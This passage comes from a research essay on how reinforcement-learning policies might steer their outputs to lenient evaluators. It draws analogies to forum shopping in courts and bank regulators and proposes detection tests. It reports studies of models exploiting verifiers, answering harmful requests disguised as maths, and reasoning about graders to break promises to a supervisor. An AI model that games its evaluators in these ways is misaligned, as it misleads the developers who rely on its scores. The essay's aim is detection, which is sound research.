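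The two rewards did not split in this way with other second-stage verifiers. They stayed close together when the verifier was the same model before fine-tuning. The policy's best average score on mathematics tests was 57.3 with that verifier, 55.6 with the fine-tuned version and 55.0 with the program alone. With xVerify, which gives a verdict without writing out any reasoning, the rewards never differed by more than 0.004.

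The policy may have steered past the strict program to reach a more lenient evaluator, or it may have learned to fool an evaluator that was already judging its wrong answers. The second explanation fits the evidence better, because wrong answers reach the language model in this cascade whatever their format. The program was also the same in every run, and getting past it would have had some value even with the verifier that had not been fine-tuned, since that verifier accepted some wrong answers too. Yet the policy trained with that verifier did not exploit it.

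Lyu and colleagues' experiments support the same conclusion. They used the same fine-tuned verifier as the only evaluator, with no strict program in front of it. Policies exploited the verifier in all three runs on hard problems with planted patterns, so fooling it was enough. The evidence is not conclusive, because these policies were smaller and probably would not have found the patterns during the run if they had not been planted.

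Their measurements also suggest why fine-tuning made such a difference. In Huang and colleagues' broad tests, both versions often accepted meaningless symbols (29.5% of the time after fine-tuning and 23.6% before). Huang and colleagues suggested that their policies were not strong enough to exploit the version without fine-tuning. But for one particular symbol, Lyu and colleagues measured acceptance rates of 63% after fine-tuning and 13% before. An average over many tricks can hide a large difference like this in the one trick that a policy will use.

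To tell the two readings apart, a developer would need to know how many answers reached the second verifier at each checkpoint, how many of those were wrong, and how many of the wrong ones it accepted. Huang and colleagues report rewards and test scores in their main results, but not these figures. Suppose that at first 50% of all answers are wrong and go to the second verifier, which accepts 10% of them, so 5% of all answers are wrong but receive credit. If the policy sends more wrong answers there, raising the share from 50% to 80%, the share wrongly credited rises to 8%. If it instead learns to write wrong answers that the verifier accepts more often, raising the acceptance rate from 10% to 60%, the share wrongly credited rises to 30%.

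The share of answers that reach the second verifier would not by itself show whether the policy was steering. That share also rises when a policy stops attempting problems and submits meaningless text, because problems it could have answered to the program's satisfaction then go to the second verifier too. Steering would change the share before the acceptance rate rose, so the order of events matters. A control run could test this more directly by sending the same proportion of answers to the second verifier at random. If the policy exploited that verifier just as quickly, its influence over which verifier judged its answers would not be the cause.

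### Evaluators that come with the prompt

Users who rate a chatbot's answers are also evaluators, and some may reward flattery or manipulation that others would punish. The chatbot cannot switch to a more lenient user by changing its answer, because the user is fixed before it responds. It could still learn to recognise lenient users and behave badly only with them.

In *It's Just a Small Weapon*, Khursheed, Morris and Roger (2026) ran a similarly structured experiment with types of request instead of types of user. They trained OpenAI's open-weight model gpt-oss-20b with one evaluator that rewarded helpful answers to harmful requests rewritten as mathematics problems. Training penalised such answers when the same requests appeared in plain language. After 60 steps, the rate of seriously harmful answers to new requests in mathematical form had risen from 8% to 82%. The rate barely changed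 for plain requests but rose somewhat for requests rewritten as computer code.

The researchers also trained versions of the model to follow a written set of principles, including one against causing harm. These versions learned more slowly, reaching 60% after 60 steps, but had almost caught up by step 120.

The model did not steer in this experiment, because the prompt alone determined which standard applied. It learned which responses were rewarded for each kind of prompt. With human raters, the same process could teach a policy to manipulate only the people who respond well to manipulation. However, the experiment did not include human raters, and the researchers designed the reward to produce different behavior for different prompts. Routing by prompt alone prevents a policy from choosing its evaluator, but the experiment shows that the policy can still learn to exploit a lenient evaluator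 when the prompt leads to one.

### Models that reason about their graders

Reinforcement alone can explain the results of the experiments on small models. More capable models might also steer by working out how developers grade them. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) tested whether a model's behaviour depends on what it believes its grader wants. The study, by Apollo Research and OpenAI, used intermediate versions of OpenAI's o3 from a training run that aimed to improve capabilities and included no safety training.

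The researchers fine-tuned two copies of each version, each on a different set of invented documents. In one set, the grader rewarded finishing the task by any means, while OpenAI's leadership preferred honesty. The other set reversed these preferences. Both copies then faced a task they could finish only by breaking a promise to a supervisor. A difference between the copies' choices would show that beliefs about the grader were affecting them.

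An early version of the model broke the promise 40% of the time when it had learned that the grader rewarded finishing, and 24% of the time when it had learned that the grader rewarded honesty. For a late version, the figures were 87% and 9%. Across 14 coding tests, the model also became more likely during training to follow the grader's preferences over those of users or developers, though the trend was stronger in some tests than in others. When the documents described a conflict that did not involve a grader, the model's behaviour changed comparatively little over training.

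In tests designed to reveal reasoning about the grader, two versions of o3 explicitly discussed it in 30–32% of transcripts and acted to satisfy it in 39–42%. Højmark and colleagues also cite an Anthropic report that early training versions of Claude Opus 4.8 speculated about what a grader would check and adapted their output accordingly.

None of these models chose between evaluators. To choose its evaluator through reasoning, a model would need a belief about which outputs go to which evaluator and a willingness to act on it. The o3 results are good evidence of that willingness, at least in models without safety training, but they do not show that a model would work out the routing for itself.

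The same method could test whether a model is willing to steer which grader judges it. One copy of the model would train on documents saying that short answers go to a lenient grader, and another copy on documents saying that long answers do. If the copies then wrote answers of different lengths, their beliefs about the graders would be affecting their work. The comparison would be useful even if neither copy mentioned graders, because a model can act on a belief without writing it down.

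## What people do when they can choose their judge or regulator

For decades, companies, state governments and banks have been able to choose who judges them. Court and regulatory records show how often they do so and, less clearly, whether they want a lenient evaluator or a competent one.

### Large bankruptcies

A US company that wants to keep operating while it renegotiates its debts can file for bankruptcy under Chapter 11. It may file where it is incorporated, where it has its main business or assets, or where an affiliated company already has a case. The last option gives large corporate groups the most freedom, because once one subsidiary with a link to the preferred court files there, all the others can too.

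Most companies file for bankruptcy in their home state, but the largest ones usually file elsewhere. In *The Real Effects of Bankruptcy Forum Shopping*, Antill and Bellon (2025) studied 160,761 bankruptcies and found that 22% of firms filed outside their home state, about half of them in Delaware. An article on the Harvard Law School Bankruptcy Roundtable (2015) reports that 209 of the 317 large public companies that filed over ten years did so in Wilmington, Delaware, or New York City, and that 186 of those 209 had their headquarters somewhere else. Courts can transfer cases that belong elsewhere, but these courts transferred only three.

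More recent figures come from Levitin (2026), in *Amicus Curiae Brief of Professor Adam J. Levitin in Support of Petitioners*. Levitin, a law professor, wrote the brief in support of creditors who objected to a company's choice of court. It covers filings from 2018 to early 2026:

| Court district | Share of cases with debts over $100 million | Share of cases with debts over $1 billion |
|---|---|---|
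| Delaware | 40% | 29% |
| Southern Texas, which includes Houston | 22% | 43% |
| Southern New York | 10% | 17% |
| Northern Texas | 4% | Counted with the others |
| New Jersey | 3% | 6% |
| All others | 20% | 5% |

The favourite court can change within a few years. LoPucki reports in *Who rules big-case bankruptcy?* that Houston received 28 of the 57 large public-company cases filed in 2020 and 2021, while Wilmington received 15. Companies were also choosing individual judges. Levitin's *Judge Shopping in Chapter 11 Bankruptcy* (2023) found that three of the country's 375 bankruptcy judges heard 55% of the large public-company cases filed in 2020. One of them, David R. Jones in Houston, heard 39%, according to *Judge Shopping in Bankruptcy* (2021), a post on the law blog Credit Slips.

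LoPucki adds that one law firm, Kirkland & Ellis, controls 40% of the cases. A firm with that large a share can use what it learns about a judge for every later client, much as a policy that learns a behavior on one prompt can repeat it on others.

Some companies create a link to a court just before they file. In the case that prompted Levitin's brief, a Multi-Color Corporation subsidiary with no operations opened a bank account in New Jersey in December 2025. Its parent put money into the account on January 13, and the subsidiary filed for bankruptcy 16 days later. The New Jersey court accepted the account as the subsidiary's principal assets. Antill and Bellon describe how Purdue Pharma, whose main business was in Connecticut, reached a court in White Plains, New York, by having a partner change its address for receiving legal papers. The account and the address are almost pure steering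 features, because they changed who would judge the case and almost nothing else about it.

The New Jersey case also shows that it can be hard for outsiders to see how a router works. Local rules imply that cases go at random to a judge in the courthouse area where the company has its link. The bank was in the Newark area, but the case went to Judge Michael Kaplan in Trenton. The district has nine judges, but since 2018 Kaplan has received half of its cases with debts over $100 million and only 9% of the smaller ones. Levitin does not allege impropriety, and Kaplan has said that large cases aren't assigned at random. The method remains unclear, so an outsider can't tell whether companies influence it.

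Showing that companies choose judges for their leniency is harder. Levitin's main evidence is a set of very fast reorganisation plans, some approved in under 24 hours even though the law sets longer periods. The three judges who heard most of the large cases approved almost all of these plans, while their caseload alone would account for only about half. But companies that want a fast plan also have a reason to file with these judges, so the difference may reflect which cases the judges received rather than how lenient they were. Average scores in a training log have the same weakness.

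### Suits against federal policy

In the federal trial courts, a plaintiff can sometimes choose a judge with certainty by choosing where to file. Vladeck's *The Growing Abuse of Single-Judge Divisions* examined where the state of Texas filed its suits. Congress divides Texas into 27 court divisions, and at the time, one judge heard every new civil case in eight of them. In just over two years, the state had brought at least 29 suits in these courts against Biden administration policies. It filed eight in Victoria, seven in Amarillo, four each in Fort Worth and Galveston, three in Lubbock, two in Tyler and one in Midland. It filed none in Austin, where its attorney general works, or in Houston, Dallas, San Antonio or El Paso.

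By October 2024, Texas had sued the federal government more than fifty times and had filed almost two-thirds of those suits in divisions where one judge hears at least 95% of cases, according to *Get In, Litigants* (2025).

Researchers usually have to infer why a party chose a court, but Texas conceded at a hearing that it had filed an immigration case in Victoria to get Judge Drew Tipton. Vladeck reports that a private group challenging the abortion drug mifepristone incorporated itself shortly before suing in Amarillo, where a single judge was certain to hear the case.

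Litigants who choose their judge can still lose. McConnell notes in *Single-Minded Criticism of Single Judge Divisions* that the court ruled against Texas in that same immigration case in March 2024.

Opponents of the second Trump administration have chosen courts differently, improving their odds of a sympathetic judge without being able to pick a particular one. Techdirt's *The Data Shows Trump's 'Radical Leftist Judge' Claims Are Pure MAGA Delusion* quotes Vladeck, who counted 67 cases in which judges had ruled on requests to block the administration's policies temporarily. With one brief exception, none of the plaintiffs had filed in a single-judge division. NewsNation's *Biden, Obama-appointed judges oversee bulk of Trump cases* reports that plaintiffs regularly filed in cities such as Boston, San Francisco and Seattle, and that Democratic presidents had appointed 161 (72%) of the 224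 judges in its breakdown.

### Banks that change regulator

The rotation of state and federal examiners showed how differently two supervisors rate the same bank when the bank can't choose between them. Banks can also change supervisors by switching between a state and a national charter. The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC) supervises national banks, so a bank that changes charter gets an entirely new set of supervisors.

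*The Effects of Bank Charter Switching on Supervisory Ratings* (Rezende, 2014) studied examinations of small and medium-sized banks from 1993 to 2012. A CAMELS rating of 3 or worse brings more frequent examinations and often higher fees. Among national banks rated 3, about a third improved at the next examination if they kept their charter, compared with two-thirds if they switched. For state banks, the figures were one-third and one-half.

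These differences could have an innocent explanation. Regulators are supposed to turn away unsound applicants, so the banks that manage to switch may already be recovering. Rezende therefore used regulators' fees, which give banks a reason to switch that is unrelated to their health. He calculated what each bank would pay under either charter if fees depended only on its size, and used that to help predict which banks would switch.

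In this analysis, moving from a national to a state charter cut the chance of a rating of 3 or worse from 12% to almost zero, and moving the other way cut it from 14% to almost zero. A simpler analysis that ignored fees gave smaller drops, from 12% to 5% and from 13% to 4%. Rezende found that most of the difference between the two analyses came from the form of the statistical model, so the evidence that switching improves ratings is stronger than the evidence for the size of the effect.

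Banks gained in both directions. If state supervisors were simply more lenient than the OCC, banks should have gained by joining them and lost by leaving. Rezende suggests that regulators may compete for banks by rating newcomers generously. Most regulators depend on fees, so they have a financial motive. New York's banking department lost 27% of its revenue when J. P. Morgan Chase moved to a national charter in 2004, according to Rosen (2005), in *Switching primary federal regulators*. Judges can compete for work without earning fees from it. Vladeck describes how a federal judge in Waco, Texas, took steps to attract patent suits until the courthouse was receiving a quarter of those filed nationwide.

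A new regulator may also be lenient because it knows less. The OCC gave Vineyard Bank a rating of 2 before the bank joined it in 2006. An OCC official later said the agency had been unaware of steps the previous regulators had taken to deal with problems at the bank. Vineyard failed in 2009.

A fixed reward model does not compete for work, but a learning router that drifts towards agreement with the policy can have an effect similar to such competition.

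#### Did switching hide risk?

Rezende also checked whether the better ratings were deserved. Among banks with the same ratings, those that had switched charter in the past four years were 173% more likely to fail, with about 0.74% failing each year compared with 0.27% of the others. Before he adjusted for ratings, the difference between the two groups was not statistically significant. We would expect this pattern if switchers were getting better ratings than equally risky banks. In an extreme example, Colonial Bank left the OCC in 2008 while the agency was pursuing a downgrade, and failed the next year.

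Rosen viewed switching regulators more favourably. He counted 2,298 changes of federal regulator between 1977 and 2003, with more than a tenth of banks switching at least once. He excluded switches that followed mergers and compared each bank's accounts before and after the change with those of similar banks that kept their regulator. Five years after a switch, return on assets had risen by 0.091 percentage points, nearly a tenth of its average level. The whole gain came from switches made after 1991. Banks held less capital after switching, but their returns did not become more erratic.

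Rosen's results on failure are mixed. In one test, banks that switched regulators after 1991 had about twice the odds of failing as other banks with similar accounts. In a second, he used each bank's accounts in the year it switched to predict that 0.30% would fail within five years, and 0.17% did. Rosen prefers the second test because the first compares switchers with banks that already had the higher returns that switching brought. But his data include only 1,028 switches from 1992 to 2001, so 0.17% is about two banks, and a couple more failures would have reversed the comparison.

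Rosen's figures also stop before the 2008 financial crisis, when many hidden risks turned into failures, while Rezende's include it. Both results can still be true, because a bank could earn more under a new regulator without becoming riskier and still get a better rating than it deserved. Rezende's result is closer to steering, where the question is whether a score rises more than the work justifies.

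### Bond issuers and patent applicants

Companies that issue bonds usually pay the agencies that rate them, and can often get ratings from several before choosing which to publish. Choosing the highest rating biases published ratings upward even if no agency is lenient. Suppose each agency is right on average, but its errors have a standard deviation of one notch and are independent of the other agencies' errors. An issuer that publishes the better of two ratings gains 0.56 of a notch on average, and one that publishes the best of three gains 0.85. These figures don't measure how often issuers choose ratings this way. An agency that depends on issuers' fees may also be tempted to become more generous.

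A policy normally can't see its scores before choosing an evaluator, but some pipelines select the favorable score for it. If two evaluators each independently accept 10% of wrong answers, a rule that gives credit when either one accepts will pass 19% of them. A cascade that sends every rejected answer to a second evaluator has the same effect.

Patent applicants are a closer parallel to a model in training, because what they write affects who examines it. The US patent office sends each application to a group of examiners who specialise in its technology. In principle, an applicant could word its claims, which define the legal rights it wants, so that the application goes to a group that grants patents more readily.

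Barber and Diestre (2022), in *Can firms avoid tough patent examiners through examiner‐shopping?*, studied a related tactic that uses citations instead of claims. The earlier patents that an applicant cites influence which examiner gets the application. In their first list of citations, submitted before the office had chosen an examiner, firms were more likely to cite patents that lenient examiners had reviewed. They tended to wait until afterwards to cite patents that tough examiners had reviewed. A patent relevant enough to cite later was presumably relevant at the start, so the timing suggests that firms were trying to influence the choice of examiner.

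The tactic was associated with firms in crowded fields of technology that had a lot to gain and little chance of having to defend the patent in court, which fits the pressure formula. Barber and Diestre argue that weaker patents tend to accumulate in fields where patents are rarely challenged.

### The case for choice

Defenders of letting parties choose argue that evaluators differ in ability as well as generosity, and that parties often know which one suits their case. They say that competition for bankruptcy cases lets some judges gain experience with large companies, which makes their courts faster and more predictable. *Bankruptcy Shopping* sets out this argument and quotes a 2018 paper in which an association of bankruptcy judges rejected LoPucki's suggestion that some judges ruled for reasons other than fact and law.

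Rosen makes a similar case for competing regulators. The public blames a regulator when a bank fails but seldom gives it credit for allowing a useful new product, so a regulator with no competitors has reason to be too cautious. Individual examiners may also prefer simple banks that are easy to assess. Being able to switch regulators protects a bank from an unreasonable examiner.

McConnell, then the Republican leader in the US Senate, offers the fullest defence of single-judge divisions. Since 1962, Congress has let people sue federal agencies where they live, because the government has lawyers in every district and ordinary plaintiffs can't easily travel to Washington. Sparsely populated areas may need only one judge. If a court assigned their cases at random across a large district, rural judges could spend whole days travelling.

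He also points out that the practice is old and has served causes its present critics admire. For years, Judge William Wayne Justice received every case filed in four of the six divisions of the Eastern District of Texas. The federal government sued Texas there to desegregate its schools because it knew who would hear the case. If single-judge divisions ended, litigants could still file in other friendly courts. McConnell counted 14 district courts where Democratic presidents had appointed every active judge.

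Travel explains why small divisions exist, but not why Texas avoided the city where its own lawyers work. The history shows that people can choose a judge for good ends, but also that plaintiffs have long picked judges they expected to be sympathetic. McConnell's point about one-party courts is stronger, because a plaintiff who files in one has already narrowed the range of likely views. Vladeck replies that judges appointed by the same party still differ, so choosing a court gives less control than choosing a judge.

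McConnell's last defence is that higher courts can correct a bad ruling, sometimes within days. This works less well in bankruptcy. Levitin notes that parties often can't appeal until a case is nearly over, and courts may then refuse to undo a plan that has already taken effect. Ordinary training has no appeal, because the policy learns from each score soon after receiving it. A reference panel that finds a score was wrong can warn the developer, but only after the update.

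#### The strongest evidence for specialisation

Antill and Bellon provide the best evidence that choosing a court can lead to better decisions. Companies that file in Delaware may differ from those that file at home, so simply comparing their results would be misleading. The researchers therefore used each company's distance from the Delaware court. Most of their tests cover about 16,000 bankruptcies of companies based in Maryland, New Jersey or Pennsylvania, according to their own summary (2026). Within each state, a company 62 miles closer to the court was 5.1 percentage points more likely to file there.

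If distance affects results only by influencing where companies file, Antill and Bellon can use the extra Delaware filings to estimate the court's own effect. They estimate that filing in Delaware made a company 31 percentage points less likely to end in liquidation and its workplaces 30 points less likely to close within three years. They also estimate that each workplace, which had 16 jobs on average before bankruptcy, kept about ten more jobs than it otherwise would have. As a check, they looked at employment in the years before bankruptcy and found no such effect.

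They attribute the benefit to the judges. For each bankruptcy judge, they measured how closely case results and experience resembled those of the average Delaware judge. After they adjusted for this, the advantage of filing in Delaware disappeared. This shows that judges matter, but it shows less clearly that expertise is the reason, because the measure includes how often a judge's cases end in liquidation. If Delaware's judges were indulgent towards companies, a judge who was merely indulgent would also score as similar to them.

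The study also provides little evidence about the most criticised cases, in which multibillion-dollar groups choose a particular judge in Houston. Its estimates apply to companies whose choice of where to file could depend on an hour's drive, and those groups are unlikely to be among them.

### Telling specialisation from leniency

A party may do better before an evaluator it chose because that evaluator is a specialist or because it is lenient. Results for people who had no say in the choice are better evidence of which explanation is right. Antill and Bellon found that filing for bankruptcy in Delaware made unsecured creditors, who have no claim on particular assets, more likely to recover something. This suggests that Delaware judges were not favouring companies at their creditors' expense, although the measure doesn't show how much creditors recovered. In training, the reference panel's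 judgments provide a similar check.

Auditors can also learn from comparing cases that received the same score, as Rezende did with bank ratings. On MATH-500, every answer that the rule-based program accepted was correct. If half of a policy's answers are correct, about 29% of those that the language model accepts will be wrong. An auditor who looked only at accepted answers would see that a pass from the language model is weaker evidence that an answer is correct.

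This comparison can mislead when evaluators receive different work. If only a fifth of the answers sent to the same language model were correct, 62% of those it accepted would be wrong, even though its standards had not changed. Rezende's result has a similar weakness, because each rating covers a range of banks and the banks that switched regulators may have been near the bottom of their range.

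Who moves, and when, can also suggest why they move. A 2005 law made courts less crowded by reducing the number of consumer bankruptcies. Antill and Bellon found that companies whose home courts became less busy were then less likely to file elsewhere, which suggests that some had been avoiding delay. But among banks, Rezende found that the unmeasured traits that made a bank more likely to switch regulators also tended to go with worse ratings. In a training pipeline, a specialised evaluator should attract the work it is best at assessing, while a lenient one should attract work that would have failed elsewhere.

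### Where the comparison breaks down

Before litigants choose where to file, their lawyers can read judges' past rulings and look up the assignment rules. Texas, for example, knew who would hear its case in Victoria before it filed. By contrast, a policy that learns only by reinforcement has to find a steering feature by chance, and some human strategies would be almost impossible to find this way. Multi-Color's subsidiary had to open an account, receive money and then file for bankruptcy, and the first two steps brought no benefit on their own. Only a model that reasoned about its evaluators would be likely to plan such a sequence.

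People also face practical obstacles and opposition. An extra 62 miles deterred some companies from filing in Delaware, and fewer than 1% of banks changed federal regulator in an average year. Creditors can object to a company's choice of court, and the Biden administration asked to move Texas's immigration case. A model in training can often change its output format without such obstacles, and there is no opposing party to object.

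A model in training also gets far more attempts than bankruptcy filers do. Levitin counted 920 large bankruptcies in about eight years. A model that produced 256 answers per training step, the number Lyu and colleagues used, would pass that count in four steps.

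## Detecting steering during training

Because a model in training makes many attempts, a developer needs tests that run alongside training. The five tests below start with checks on stored outputs, which need few resources, and end with a reference panel, which needs the most. Most of the evidence for these tests comes from policies that fool a single evaluator.

### Track where outputs go

Before training, the developer chooses a fixed set of a few hundred prompts. At every checkpoint (a saved copy of the policy), the policy answers all of them and the router assigns each answer to an evaluator. The developer records the share assigned to each evaluator, which doesn't require running the evaluators.

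This share can change noticeably before the reward does. In the earlier worked example, a strict evaluator passes 40% of answers, a lenient one passes 70%, and the lenient one's share rises from 14% to 86%. After 50 steps, that share has reached 22%, while the pass rate has risen only from 44.2% to 46.6%. With one answer to each of 300 prompts, the change in share would be hard to attribute to chance, but the change in pass rate would be too small to distinguish from noise.

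The developer should also compare answers to the same prompt. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* found that, within each prompt, incorrect claims tended to rise with the rubric score. Pooling the prompts hid this pattern because hard prompts had both lower rubric scores and more errors. The overall share of answers that include the box can mislead in the same way if a policy leaves out the box on hard questions and includes it more often on easy ones, so the developer should record this share separately for easy and hard prompts.

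If the share of outputs going to a particular evaluator stays flat, steering is unlikely on prompts like those in the set. But if the set contains stored conversations, it can't reveal a policy that steers through its own earlier replies. Testing for this requires the policy to write all of its replies in the conversation. A rising share shows that outputs are going to a different evaluator than before, but doesn't explain why.

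### Split the rise in reward

The next step is to work out how much of the rise in reward would have happened if routing had stayed the same. The developer takes one sample of answers from an early checkpoint and one from the current checkpoint, and runs every evaluator on all of both samples. Then:

part at constant routing = Σₖ (early share of evaluator *k*) × (rise in *k*'s average score between the two samples)

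part from changed routing = total rise in reward − part at constant routing

For the worked example, the figures are:

| | Early | Current |
|---|---|---|
| Share of answers sent to the lenient evaluator | 14% | 86% |
| Strict evaluator's average on the whole sample | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| Lenient evaluator's average on the whole sample | 0.70 | 0.70 |
| Pass rate in training | 0.442 | 0.658 |

Neither evaluator's average has changed, so the whole gain of 0.216 comes from changed routing. It equals the change in share (0.72) times the leniency gap (0.30). In the version where the steering feature also lowers the pass rate by 10 points, the reward still rises by 0.126, which is the gain of 0.216 from changed routing minus a loss of 0.09 at constant routing.

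Using each evaluator's average from the training logs saves computation but can reverse the result. Suppose half of a policy's answers are right throughout training, and the evaluators have the MATH-500 error rates. At first, the language model receives 10% of answers, right and wrong alike. The policy then learns to send every wrong answer to the language model and every right one to the program, which raises the pass rate from 46% to 62%. In the logs, the program's average doubles because the program no longer receives wrong answers. With log averages, the formula would show a gain of 38 points at constant routing and a loss of 22 from changed routing. When both evaluators score every answer in both samples, the formula correctly attributes the whole increase to routing.

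Neither part shows whether the gain is deserved. The part at constant routing includes both real improvement and any success at fooling the evaluators. The part from changed routing may include correct work that an overly strict evaluator no longer judges.

To estimate when steering began, a developer could adapt the method Wang and colleagues used to date when a model began exploiting a bonus. They looked for the step at which score inflation and the spread of the rewarded feature had both passed a threshold, tried 12 pairs of thresholds, and took the most frequent date. For steering, the two measures would be the part of the score increase that comes from changed routing and the share of outputs the lenient evaluator judges. The date may be imprecise if the feature spreads slowly. For one of the features Wang and colleagues studied, the candidate dates ranged from step 301 to step 443.

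### Send a few outputs to a random evaluator

The developer can also change the training code so that a random 5% of outputs bypass the router and go to a randomly drawn evaluator. Real improvement would raise the pass rate of both these outputs and the routed ones. In the worked example, with both evaluators equally likely, the pass rate of the routed outputs rises, while the randomly assigned outputs pass 55% of the time at both the start and the end.

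The same data can test whether a suspected feature steers the choice of evaluator. When the router chooses the evaluator, outputs with the feature pass 67% of the time and outputs without it pass 43% of the time. Under random assignment, both pass 55% of the time, because the feature no longer affects which evaluator scores them. If the feature marked better work, a difference would remain.

This test is useful where evaluators can't all score the same stored output, for example because people do some of the grading. It also covers faults that appear only in live training, such as timeouts. Its weakness is that it needs a lot of outputs. For two groups with pass rates near *p* and a difference of *d* between them, the standard approximation is:

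outputs per group = (1.96 + 0.84)² × 2p(1 − p) ÷ d²

The 1.96 limits false alarms to 5%, and the 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting a real difference. If the pass rate is 50%, the developer needs about 390 outputs per group to detect a 10-point difference, about 1,570 for a 5-point difference, and about 9,800 for a 2-point difference. *evalci* (Chandrahas, 2026) describes a Python library that performs this calculation.

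A run with 256 answers per step would assign about 13 of them at random, so collecting 1,570 randomly assigned answers would take about 120 steps. If only 5% of answers had the suspected feature, collecting 1,570 randomly assigned answers with it would take about 2,450 steps. The test is therefore better at confirming that a common feature affects routing than at detecting a rare one early.

The formula also assumes that outputs are independent, and answers to the same prompt usually aren't. Xin (2026), in *Are Verifier Errors Independent Within a GRPO Group?*, studied 24,998 groups of eight answers to mathematics problems. Verifier errors within a group had a correlation of 0.53, which reduces the information in eight answers to that in fewer than two:

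effective number = 8 ÷ (1 + 7 × 0.53) = 1.7

If the developer assigned whole groups of eight at random and their scores were equally correlated, it would need about 7,400 outputs instead of 1,570. Xin notes that shared difficulty may explain some of the correlation, but the loss of information is the same whatever the cause. Drawing at most one answer per prompt avoids this loss. Where that isn't possible, *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) gives formulas for the uncertainty of clustered scores.

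Testing many features also makes false alarms more likely. With 20 harmless features and independent tests, the chance of at least one false alarm is 64%. Chandrahas's library includes Holm's correction, which requires stronger evidence as the number of comparisons grows. With 20 features, the strongest result must meet a threshold 20 times stricter than usual, which raises the required sample size to about 3,000 outputs per group.

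### Remove the feature and keep the content

A good way to find features that might steer the router is to compare answers to the same prompt that went to different evaluators. The most direct test of a suspected feature is to remove it from stored outputs without changing their content, then run the router and all the evaluators on both versions of each output. If the feature only steers, removing it will change which evaluator the output is sent to but not the score any evaluator gives it.

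The router in Xin's paper would suit this test. It sorts mathematical answers by their form and sends each form to the verifier that was most accurate on it. Small numbers go to a numerical check, and answers ending in a full stop go to a language model, CompassVerifier. Adding a full stop to a number could therefore change which verifier scores it. Xin did not train a policy with this router, so it is unknown whether a policy would exploit this.

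Tiwari, Tomar and colleagues (2026) applied the same idea to a single evaluator in *Reward Under Attack*. They trained a small Qwen model on problems from AIME, a US mathematics competition, using a reward model that scores each step of the reasoning. On new problems, the average reward rose from 0.246 before training to 0.641 after. When the researchers rephrased the trained model's solutions without changing the mathematics, the reward fell to 0.472. Style therefore accounted for 0.169 of the 0.395 gain, or 43%.

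The other 57% of the gain may not have been real improvement. The model's accuracy on its training problems never exceeded about 4%, so much of the content that kept its reward after rephrasing must also have been wrong. Removing one feature shows how much that feature contributed, but other faults may have contributed to the rest of the gain.

Tests on ordinary text may also be falsely reassuring. When Tiwari and colleagues rephrased solutions from an existing benchmark, the reward usually changed by less than 0.1, although they used a larger version of the reward model for that test. A developer should run the removal test on the current policy's outputs, because the policy may have learned to exploit weaknesses that ordinary text doesn't trigger.

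The edits need checking too. Tiwari and colleagues had GPT-4o confirm that the rewrites in their benchmark kept the same operations, results and logic, and they reviewed by hand any pair whose reward changed by more than 0.5. Reber, Richardson and colleagues (2024) found in *RATE* that a language model asked to change one property of a text often changes others, for example by correcting typos. Comparing the original with the rewrite then measures the combined effect of the intended and unintended changes.

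Their solution is to rewrite twice. The model removes the feature, then puts it back, and the researcher compares the two rewritten versions, so side effects such as corrected typos should appear in both. The method assumes that side effects are the same whether the model removes the feature or adds it, and that they add to the score independently of the feature. A router with a sharp threshold could violate the second assumption, because a corrected typo might change the route of one version and not the other. If a program can remove the feature exactly, as with a box around an answer, a single edit is enough.

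### Rescore accepted work with a reference panel

Only a reference panel or a similar outside standard can establish whether the lenient evaluator was right to accept the work. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* describes a method that developers could adapt to a routed pipeline. The researchers trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model on medical and science questions, and one verifier decided whether each answer met each criterion in a rubric. Every 25 training steps, the model answered 300 fixed test prompts per subject, and three of the most capable models (GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6) graded the answers against the same criteria.

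The researchers looked only at criteria that the training verifier had newly credited since the previous checkpoint. They counted a credit as incorrect only if all three panel members rejected it. The exploitation rate is the share of new credit that was incorrect, weighted by each criterion's importance in the rubric.

| Training verifier | Agreement with the panel (medical, science) | Exploitation rate, medical | Exploitation rate, science |
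|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini (weak) | 82.9%, 75.8% | Rose from 39% to 65% | Rose from 63% to 75% |
| GPT-OSS-120B (strong) | 92.1%, 92.1% | 15–21%, no upward trend | 19–28%, no upward trend |

Even the strong verifier gave some incorrect credit throughout, so the trend in incorrect credit is more informative than its level. HealthBench scores supported the panel's warning. The medical policy trained with the weak verifier scored highest at step 200 and had lost a quarter of its gain by step 450, while the one trained with the strong verifier kept almost all of its.

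When a pipeline routes work to different evaluators, the developer should split newly accepted work by whether its evaluator changed since the previous checkpoint. If the model is steering, most of the incorrect acceptances would be in work that changed evaluator, whereas if it is fooling an evaluator, they would also increase in work that kept the same one. If the panel approves most of the work that changed evaluator, the earlier evaluator was probably too strict.

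Because panels are expensive, the researchers also tried a signal that uses no evaluator. They put the rubric in the prompt, sampled answers, and measured how much less likely the policy was to produce the same answers without the rubric. This gap narrows as the policy learns to meet the rubric unprompted. Across checkpoints, its correlation with the panel's scores was between 0.91 and 0.97, and in all four runs it was narrowest within 100 steps of the panel's highest score. Because no evaluator is involved, a policy can't improve this measure by changing which evaluator judges it. The gap can suggest when a policy has stopped improving, but not whether steering is the reason.

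### False alarms

Genuine improvement can change routing. For example, a policy that learns to finish its calculations puts more results in boxes. In such cases, the reward also rises when routing is held constant, and the panel agrees that the work is better.

An evaluator can also become more lenient in practice without any change to its settings or to the routing. Gupta and Joshi cite a verifier that works without reference answers and rejected 68% of a weak model's wrong answers but only 17% of a strong model's, probably because a strong model's mistakes are harder to spot. That result comes from comparing different models, not from following one through training. Gupta and Joshi recommend measuring error rates on the policy's own outputs at the start and end of a run.

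A change in the mix of prompts can look like steering in the training logs. Suppose the lenient evaluator receives 10% of mathematics answers and 60% of essays. If essays grow from 20% to 50% of the training data and mathematics answers make up the rest, the evaluator's share of all answers rises from 20% to 35%, even though the policy has not changed. Its share of answers to a fixed set of prompts would stay the same.

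Router updates are harder to rule out because they affect fixed prompts too. To check for them, the developer should keep a copy of the original router and run both versions on old and new outputs. Suppose the share of outputs sent to the lenient evaluator has risen from 14% to 40%. If the new router sends it 38% of the old outputs and the old router sends it 15% of the new ones, the change came almost entirely from the router. That rules out ordinary steering by the policy, but if the router learns from the policy's training loss, that training may have made it favour the lenient evaluator.

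### Misses

The most serious detection failure occurs when the panel misses the same flaws as the lenient evaluator. The panel then accepts the bad work that the model steered to that evaluator, so the steering looks like legitimate specialisation.

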